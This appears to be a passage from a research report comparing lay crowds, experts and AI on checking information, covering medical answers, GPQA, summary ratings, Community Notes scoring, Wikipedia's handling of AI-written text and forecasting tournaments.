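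The study's reference standard has a problem, though, because the physicians who labeled the AI answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI's answers as much less accurate than the doctors'. So the "low accuracy" label may be too harsh for some of the answers that laypeople accepted. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Someone with a real illness might read more carefully, or know something relevant about their own case.

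### Questions that a web search couldn't answer

The participants in that study were giving their impressions. People with more skill and the means to look things up might do better. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a test from 2023, gives some idea of how much better. It consists of multiple-choice science questions meant to require real understanding, so that searching for the answer would not be enough.

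According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts scored 34%, even though the non-experts could use the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. (Artificial Analysis gives these figures beside GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they belong to the full set of 448.)

The non-experts' results on Diamond itself mean less than they seem to, because the test's makers used those results to choose the questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the subset contains only questions that the experts answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts did. This guaranteed that a majority of the three non-experts would be wrong on each of the 198 questions.

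AI models have since overtaken both groups. As of September 1, 2026, the best score Vals AI had recorded on Diamond was 95.45%, by a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several other models were close behind. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so near the maximum. If a skilled non-expert disagrees with one of these models on a question like this, the non-expert is now almost always the one who is wrong.

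GPQA doesn't quite settle whether non-experts can check such answers, because it measured how well people could find an answer, and it can be easier to spot a flaw in someone else's worked solution than to solve the problem yourself. But a person who can't tell which of four options is right, even with access to the web, is not in a strong position to approve the model's answer.

### Rating summaries

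Checking a summary of a news story ought to be much easier than graduate-level science, because the article is there to compare it with. The results from one widely used set of ratings are nevertheless poor. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, returned to SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts in summarization research had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

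- coherence: whether the sentences build on each other
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content
- consistency: whether it sticks to the facts in the article
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed

Haldar and colleagues compared the crowd's median score with the experts' median, then did the same for two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but treats a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. As with kappa, a negative figure means agreement was worse than chance. For comparison, the last column gives the average agreement between one expert and the other two.

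| | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

The AI judges agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did on every criterion except fluency, where all three did badly. The consistency result is the most surprising. In one summary, a football columnist comes on as a late substitute in a match, but in the article he was mocking a player who did. The experts gave this summary 1 out of 5 for consistency, and a reader doesn't need a background in summarization research to see why.

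The crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and used it to score all four criteria. Their scores on the criteria rose and fell together, while the experts distinguished between the criteria much more clearly. The workers' most common score on every criterion was 4.

Some of the gap probably reflects how people used the scale. The experts' median fluency score was 5 on 86% of the summaries, so someone who usually gives a 4 will disagree with them most of the time even if their opinions are similar. The experts also had a second round to correct their scores, which raised their agreement with each other from 0.41 to 0.71. After the first round, they had agreed slightly less than the crowd workers did (0.49, on a somewhat different version of alpha). It is hard to say how the workers would have done with the same opportunity.

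The summaries also came from systems that predate today's language models, and they contain more surface errors than a current model would make. Lay checkers would probably do worse on modern summaries, which have fewer clumsy sentences for them to notice.

### Is fluency to blame?

One possible explanation for these results is that lay crowds do well when errors are visible and participants get feedback, and badly when they have only the quality of the writing to judge by. The evidence for the role of feedback is stronger than the evidence for the other parts of this explanation.

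The medical answers only partly fit the explanation. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', even when the AI's answers had low accuracy, and trusted them at least as much as the doctors'. Some of the doctors' replies were full of typing errors and medical shorthand, which may have put readers off. But a standard readability formula found no significant difference between the doctors' answers and the AI's, and their lengths were similar. Shekar and colleagues didn't test the same advice in clear and clumsy versions, so we can't tell from their results whether the clarity caused the trust.

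GPQA is a clearer counterexample. The non-experts did only slightly better than guessing, even though choosing between four short options leaves little room for good writing to mislead anyone. The summaries are a different kind of counterexample, because the evidence of an error was in the article and the crowd still didn't reliably find it. People who have no particular reason to look closely can miss errors that anyone could see by looking.

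The question also stayed the same throughout each of the successful image tasks. A user who learned from one clip what a B-line looks like could use that knowledge on the next, and the researchers could use the user's record to predict how good the next vote would be. GPQA's questions varied so much that feedback would have taught the non-experts much less, since learning the answer to a chemistry question is little help with one about quantum physics. On this view, the summaries were a missed opportunity for feedback, because people could practice checking a summary against its article.

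Lay judgments of written answers can have some value even without practice. In Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues' *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five assessments per response. They looked for behavior such as correcting a user's mistaken belief or asking a question when a request was unclear. The workers' average score agreed moderately well with the scores of an AI judge, OpenAI's o3 (alpha = 0.58). A single worker agreed much less with the average of the other workers (alpha = 0.32).

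Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for AI judges. It also gives some support to crowds, because averaging the scores of a handful of inconsistent workers produced results much closer to a capable model's than their individual scores would suggest. But the study had no expert panel, so the agreement doesn't show that either the crowd or the model was right. When Sturgeon and colleagues looked at disagreements themselves, they tended to side with the AI judge, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

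The workers also had more guidance than the readers of the medical answers did. Their materials were as close as possible to the AI judge's, which listed specific faults and the number of points to deduct for each. For responses to a mistaken belief, the judge's materials also identified the false statement, which makes it much easier to check whether a response corrects it.

Chatbot answers about medicines could be split up in a similar way. If pharmacists marked 200 answers about taking HIV drugs with antacids, a crowd could probably practice on them until it caught most of the mistakes about timing. But the next patient might ask about a blood thinner, and the pharmacists would then have to mark a new set of answers.

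## How accurate are Community Notes and Wikipedia?

The medical information that Community Notes and Wikipedia publish is mostly accurate, but both leave a lot out. X's algorithm holds back many accurate notes, and Wikipedia's drug articles often lack details patients need. Most of the evidence comes from checks of claims made by people, though one large trial looked at notes written by AI.

### From a post to a published note

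Suppose a popular post on X tells people with HIV that they can take antacids with rilpivirine as long as they take them two hours apart. Any user can flag the post as possibly misleading. Users who meet X's activity requirements can also become contributors, who write notes and rate other people's. One contributor might write that people need to wait four hours after taking rilpivirine before they take an antacid, and link to the drug's label. Since July 2025, people have also been able to connect AI systems that write notes to Community Notes.

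Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm recalculates the scores every hour. A note that passes goes through a short preview period and then appears under the post for everyone. Its status can change until it locks two weeks after the author wrote the note. Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

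The algorithm doesn't simply count votes. It uses bridging, which means that a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

### How the algorithm scores a note

X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm works out who disagrees with whom from their past ratings, using a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

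Here μ is the average rating across the system, iₙ is the note's quality score, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ. Both are positions on a line centered on zero, so the product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. In practice, the line roughly matches the political spectrum from left to right.

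The main version of the Community Notes algorithm publishes a note only if the note has a quality score of at least 0.40, has a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and meets some other conditions. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes these rules and tests an alternative.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either −0.6 or 0.6. If both groups rate a note 1, every rating is 0.5 above average. The viewpoint term can't account for this, because whatever it adds for one group it subtracts for the other, so the extra 0.5 goes to the note's quality score. If one group rates the note 1 and the other rates it 0, the viewpoint term fully accounts for the differences from the average, and the quality score is zero.

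A note that only one group has rated is harder to judge. If all its raters have a viewpoint of 0.6 and give it a 1, the note could be good or it could just suit their politics. The algorithm favors the political explanation because it fits the ratings while penalizing large numbers, and the penalty is 0.15 times the square of the quality score but only 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint. With many such ratings, and the raters' own numbers held fixed, the lowest penalty that accounts for the extra 0.5 comes from a quality score of about 0.18 and a viewpoint of about 0.54, so the note fails both tests even though everyone who rated it found it helpful.

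Laprevotte points out that an extra "helpful" rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can lower the note's quality score, because it makes shared politics a more convincing explanation for the note's support.

### The penalty for having few ratings

The penalty on quality also affects notes with support from both sides. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note started with about nine "ghost" ratings of zero (8.97, to be exact). To see the effect, take each real rating and subtract the parts due to the overall average, the rater's leniency and the shared viewpoint. If a note has k ratings and the average of what remains is r, then:

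quality score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Setting this to at least 0.40 and solving for k gives k ≥ 3.59 / (r − 0.40), so the number of ratings a note needs depends heavily on how far its average is above the threshold:

| Average adjusted rating | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.41 | 359 |

The penalty prevents a note from being published on the strength of a handful of lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back well-liked notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other test in the main algorithm and failed only on the quality score. About a third of them had an average above 0.40, so they would have passed with enough similar ratings. But of the 152,749 such notes that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

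Laprevotte's alternative rule publishes a note if its support is at least as strong, on both sides, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X didn't. A separate group of raters, sampled to represent the rater population, found those notes about as helpful as the ones that only X's algorithm published. This suggests that many notes waiting for ratings are no worse than the ones readers see.

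### How laypeople compare with fact-checkers

The case for trusting a politically mixed crowd draws heavily on *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook supplied 207 articles that its systems had selected for reasons such as being widely shared, likely to be false, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines. Half of them also saw each article's publisher.

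The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49% of the articles, and their kappa was 0.38. Their ratings on a more detailed accuracy scale had an average correlation of 0.62. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups of laypeople who could see the publisher. The average rating from eight laypeople had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 had a correlation of 0.66.

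It would be easy to conclude that 22 laypeople are better than a fact-checker, but the comparison favors the crowd. As with the majority of five dermatologists, the average of three fact-checkers is easier to agree with than any one of them. If every pair of fact-checkers has a correlation of 0.62 and their ratings are equally spread out, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would have a correlation with the average of the three of about:

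0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

By this estimate, the crowd nearly matched a single professional, which is impressive for people who had read a few lines and done no research.

The crowd did best on the clearest cases. If you randomly pick one true article and one that isn't true, a crowd of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. This figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% to 78% for the rest. The crowd is therefore not much help with the hardest claims, where professionals disagree, although some of those claims may not have had a clear answer.

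None of the articles was known to be AI output. Allen and colleagues also chose which articles each person rated, while Community Notes contributors on X choose for themselves, so people with strong feelings about a subject have more influence there.

### Are the notes themselves accurate?

The best-known medical evidence is a 2024 *JAMA* study led by John Ayers. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the researchers collected 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 657 were about COVID-19 vaccination. The evaluators worked with an infectious disease physician and a virologist. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the evaluators reviewed a random sample of 205 notes and agreed with one another on accuracy 96% of the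 time before resolving their differences.

About 200 of the notes (97.5%) were judged entirely accurate, four (2%) partly accurate and one (0.5%) inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as published research, and another 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets.

The 97.5% figure is the share of notes that were right, and it doesn't show how many false posts about vaccines received a note. UC San Diego quotes one of the researchers saying that only a fraction did. Another said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", which volunteers can correct most easily. A note saying that vaccines don't contain microchips takes much less expertise than one about the timing of an HIV drug.

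Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and many people can find an accurate note unnecessary or unfair. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in a set from X. They considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

Raters can also approve notes that are wrong. If people on both political sides share a misconception, as they might about leaving two hours between medicines, a note that repeats it could pass. The bridging rule protects against political bias but not against errors unrelated to politics. De la Fuente and colleagues also found dozens of references to Kremlin-linked propaganda sites in approved notes, although most of the 50 top-rated notes they examined cited reliable sources.

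Part of the accuracy of Community Notes comes from experts outside the system. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that crowds tend to rely on professionals' published fact-checks when checking a claim requires information that isn't available online. A professional might call a hospital or ask a virologist, and a volunteer can then link to the result. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, likewise describes notes as a supplement to professional work. Volunteers may have fewer fact-checks to cite if platforms stop paying professionals because volunteers seem able to replace them.

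### Notes that never appear, and notes that come too late

Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes and Meta about 6%. Some of the rest are rightly rejected because they are wrong, off-topic or duplicates of better notes. But Laprevotte also cites research finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

Some of the failures may occur because people disagree about more than politics. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the scoring model to 212.9 million ratings, using two viewpoint numbers for each person instead of the one in X's model. The first again matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second number improved the model's predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit it, while adding a third helped little.

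Medical notes often cite a health agency, and two people with the same politics can have very different opinions of that agency. If both find the note helpful, X's model places them at the same point and does not count this as agreement between people who differ.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at Community Notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement about institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. It is unclear how many of the unpublished notes should have appeared. Their quality scores were low whether or not the scoring accounted for disagreement about institutions, and some may have been less helpful. A system that requires agreement between people who trust health agencies and people who don't will struggle to publish notes that rely on those agencies.

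Notes that do appear often come late. Laprevotte reports that they appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while de la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours for notes from March 2024 to March 2025. The two figures may be compatible, because a minority of very slow notes would raise the average above the median. Laprevotte also cites research suggesting that about 80% of the engagement with a post has usually happened by the time a note becomes visible.

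Emergencies are even harder for Community Notes. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 widely seen posts that made false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took a median of 46 hours to appear. About half of the other posts had a proposed note that never got enough support to be shown.

Professionals are not necessarily faster than volunteers. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. But Augenstein and colleagues cite a study in which the crowd was quicker than experts in less than 6% of cases. That may be partly because volunteers often write about claims that professionals have already checked.

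In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and rated professional and community fact-checking on trust, scale and effect on misinformation. They concluded that neither does well on all three. They favor combining volunteers' speed with experts' review of the most important claims, though few of the studies tested this combination directly.

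Gaps in coverage can also mislead people. Allen and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which readers who see warnings on some false claims assume that claims without a warning have passed a check. (Coordinated groups can also keep accurate notes from appearing, by rating them unhelpful.)

### When an AI writes the note

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is one of the few studies in which a large public crowd judged AI outputs outside a laboratory. Li and Bakker built a system that searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note and, if so, wrote one. From November 2025 to January 2026, it posted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

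X published 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but its rules put the AI at a disadvantage. The AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22.

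That gap matters because the scoring penalizes notes with few ratings. With Laprevotte's figure of about nine ghost ratings, a note with 51 ratings needs an average adjusted rating of 0.47 to reach the threshold, while a note with 22 needs 0.56. Two equally good notes could therefore have different outcomes just because one came later.

Li and Bakker tried two fairer comparisons. The first used individual ratings and adjusted for differences between raters and between notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political center scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

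In the second comparison, the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged all of its notes. AI notes again had higher average quality scores (0.21 compared with 0.18). Slightly more of them would have qualified for publication under X's rules (2.40% compared with 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance. All these figures are low because so few ratings remained.

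The AI's advantage was especially large on posts about health and medicine or conspiracy theories. Li and Bakker suggest this is because these subjects have well-established sources for a system to find. Raters were also more likely to describe the AI's notes as neutral and well sourced.

The trial shows that people found the AI's notes more helpful, but not that the notes were more accurate, because the crowd's ratings were not checked against a reference standard. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople also gave high marks to medical answers that physicians had called inaccurate. Raters may do better here, since the notes cite sources they can open and X labels AI notes as such, but they may not open the sources. Having a panel of doctors grade the health notes would have provided much stronger evidence.

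The fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* had similar reservations. Many already used AI to find evidence or summarize documents, but they worried about invented sources and persuasive errors, and many wanted a person to review each note before publication. On X, the crowd does this review, but it judges whether notes are helpful.

### How Wikipedia checks a claim

According to research cited in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, the two sources that Community Notes cite most often are Wikipedia and X itself. Wikipedia checks claims differently from Community Notes. Its rules require that readers can trace a claim to a reliable published source, and its editors don't vote on whether the claim is true. Anyone can correct the antacid advice by citing the drug's label, but an editor who knows only from experience that the advice is wrong can't say so in the article.

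Most of Wikipedia's checks happen after an edit is public. Automatic filters screen edits for known signs of abuse, and a program called ClueBot NG has used machine learning to find vandalism since 2010. Volunteers patrol lists of recent changes and new pages. An editor who doubts a claim can ask for a source, remove the sentence or raise it on the article's discussion page, where people argue about what the sources support. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of each article, so readers can see who added a sentence and editors can undo the change.

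Administrators, who are experienced volunteers, can restrict editing of a page to established accounts. They can also delete an article, either immediately if it plainly breaks certain rules or after other editors discuss it.

In principle, Wikipedia's reliance on sources gives an informed minority more power than it has in a vote. If one editor has the drug label and ten remember a rule of thumb, the article should follow the label. This only works if someone with the right source edits the article, and popular subjects attract far more of those people than obscure ones. Errors also stay visible until someone notices them, whereas Community Notes hides a note until enough people have approved it. Wikipedia therefore covers much more, but it also shows readers text that nobody has checked yet.

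*Evolution of Wikipedia's medical content* counted 30,000 medical articles on Wikipedia in English in March 2017 and another 164,000 in other languages. Together they were read more than 10 million times a day. *Wikipedia and Medicine* cites surveys in which 50% to 70% of physicians said they used Wikipedia for health information.

### How accurate are the medical articles?

The most famous test of Wikipedia's accuracy was in 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* without saying which was which. Across 42 pairs, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article compared with three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors in total. *Britannica* strongly disputed the method. Nearly all the text has changed since then, so the test is now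 mainly of historical interest.

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared facts about 100 drugs from standard German pharmacology textbooks with Wikipedia's German articles. The information in Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete, and the results for the English version were similar.

The gaps were largest in pharmacokinetics, which covers how the body absorbs, processes and removes a drug. Wikipedia had 68% of the textbooks' information on that subject, compared with 91% on what the drugs are for. An article could omit, for example, that rilpivirine needs an acidic stomach for absorption and still contain no false statement.

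*Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* describes an earlier study with a similar pattern. The study looked for answers to a set of drug questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a professionally edited source. It found answers to 82.5% of them in Medscape and 40% in Wikipedia. Wikipedia had few factual errors but often lacked doses, interactions and warnings about who shouldn't take a drug. Some of these gaps were deliberate, because Wikipedia's guidelines discourage listing doses in case someone changes a number and a reader is harmed.

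Volunteers thus seem better at keeping false statements out of these articles than at making sure nothing important is missing. That is what you would expect from a process that examines one sentence at a time. An editor can notice a wrong sentence just by comparing it with a source, but somebody has to know that a warning exists to notice that it is missing.

The two studies also leave a lot uncertain. Medical students have to learn about the 100 drugs, so the articles on them probably get more attention than those on rarely used medicines. The textbooks could themselves be out of date or incomplete. Both studies were done before chatbots, when writing a convincing paragraph about a drug took some effort.

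### Finding text that an AI wrote

That effort used to help editors decide whom to trust. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, explains in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that they judged newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Now anyone can produce text like that in seconds. (Wiki Education is a nonprofit that helps universities use Wikipedia in teaching.)

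Ross has found that current models can often state correct facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to match each claim with a source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, said he had always found that student work flagged as AI-written failed Wikipedia's sourcing standard in some way.

According to a Taiwanese news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources that existed but were irrelevant. The French source was about a different species. A reader who checked only that the sources existed would have missed the problem.

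WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, has written a guide to finding AI-written text on Wikipedia. Editors look for suspicious wording or formatting, then check whether the citations support the text. If they don't, the editors use the article's history to find who added the passage and check that person's other recent edits, which may well include more AI-written text. They can then fix or remove the text, talk to the person who added it, or take the case to a public noticeboard.

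Software can narrow the search for AI-written text. Before adopting a detector made by Pangram Labs, Wiki Education ran years of old student work through it. The detector flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of Wiki Education's own programs, reports that the detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, or about 6%. Neither result shows how much AI text the detector missed. Researchers at Princeton University estimated a similar rate for English Wikipedia as a whole, finding signs of AI in about 5% of some 3,000 new articles from August 2024.

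As 林 explains, Wikipedia's rule for fast deletion requires clear signs that a machine produced the page and nobody properly reviewed it, typically invented references or a leftover phrase in which the chatbot addresses its user. Even a very high score from an AI detector is not enough. Leftover phrases are easy to remove, so the rule mainly catches careless people, and someone has to read the sources to judge other pages.

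### What the rules now allow

English Wikipedia introduced the fast-deletion rule in August 2025. At the time, one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". A later guideline prohibited generating new articles from scratch with AI, but it did not cover adding AI text to existing ones.

On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with a broader ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor explaining that reports about AI text had been overwhelming volunteers. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that they overwhelmingly supported the change.

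The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, but Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. The German edition has gone further. Almost two-thirds of voters there backed a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

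The exception for translation has also caused problems. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organization that relied mostly on low-paid contractors, who pasted articles into popular chatbots. They had instructions not to change the content unless they had checked that the chatbot's output was correct. But a translator who isn't a specialist may be unable to tell when a fluent translation changes the meaning of a technical sentence.

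Wikipedia has also begun to intervene before people publish. Since September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has warned people who paste in text that carries hidden traces of a major chatbot, and editions in other languages followed in October. In September, the English edition also introduced an automatic filter that looks for citations that may have come from an AI. Both tools depend on traces that a determined user can remove.

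All of this assumes that the sources are sound. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. An editor who checks a false sentence against one of these pages may find that the page supports it, because the AI that wrote the page had already made the same mistake.

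## What do forecasting crowds show about laypeople and specialists?

Volunteers with good track records forecast world events about as well as specialists do, and in 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with both. Forecasters are easier to compare than most other kinds of checkers because their forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, while someone who approves a sentence on Wikipedia may never find out whether it was correct.

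### Scoring a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as election results, and the organizers score the forecasts afterwards. Most use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, asked whether a published psychology finding would hold up when another team tested it with new data. Researchers answered through a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's probability. They put the chance at 17%. A separate market of trading algorithms put it at 71%. The finding did not hold up, so the scores were:

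- researchers: (0.17 − 0)² = 0.03
- algorithms: (0.71 − 0)² = 0.50

Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score gives people a reason to report what they believe. If you think an event has an 80% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If you say 100% to sound confident, your expected score rises to 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, which is worse.

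### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their average or median. Organizers can also give more weight to forecasters with better past scores, for the same reasons that apply to other kinds of judgment.

A third method, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. Imagine two people who both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that justifies going up to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should be more confident than that. Odds of 7 to 3, multiplied by odds of 7 to 3, are 49 to 9, or about 84%. Extremizing makes this kind of correction with a formula:

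extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average, and a is a number above 1 that organizers estimate from past questions. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. But if the two people had read the same news story, 70% would have been right, and extremizing would have made the forecast overconfident. Extremizing can also cause overconfidence with a panel of chatbots that learned from much the same text.

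### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

The best-known test of these methods was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, funded from 2011 to 2015. The agency picked five teams to look for better ways of forecasting world events (Good Authority, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*). One was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe ways to improve such forecasts, including choosing better forecasters, using psychological methods and combining answers with better algorithms.

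The Good Judgment Project called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Calibration Ledger's *Good Judgment Project Superforecasters* lists an average Brier score of about 0.25 for them and 0.37 for a control group, though it cites these figures without recomputing them. The project used an older version of the score, which gives values twice as large as the newer version, so always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.5.

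Good Judgment's best method was also 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market for US intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The method used an algorithm to pool answers from several dozen superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers, while the analysts traded in a market. When Good Judgment's volunteers also used a market, their results differed only slightly from the analysts', so much of the 34.7% may have come from the algorithm. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim, made in press reports of this result, that superforecasters were 30% better than analysts with access to secret information.

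Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the wider research. They found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat specialists. Even a clear win over the analysts wouldn't have settled that question, because the tournament covered many subjects and an analyst who works full-time on one country isn't a specialist in the others.

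It is also unclear whether the analysts' market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the two in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, but *Too soon to tell* (2019) disputes that their results show an advantage for the market. The comparison is difficult partly because reports often use phrases such as "it is likely that", which somebody has to turn into a number before scoring them. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, the US intelligence community does not systematically score its own estimates, so these specialists lack a track record they could use to answer their critics.

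### When specialists and superforecasters disagreed about AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and were encouraged to change each other's minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

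Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
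| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the specialists thought success was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. But if the question is scored as yes-or-no, the specialists get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters get 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

This doesn't mean people should always trust the specialists. They also expected faster progress on green technology than the superforecasters did, and that made their forecasts less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

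Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

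The results do not help much to settle the larger disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity. In a follow-up, 22 people chosen for their opposing views discussed the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the risk at 20%, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In the original tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't favor either side.

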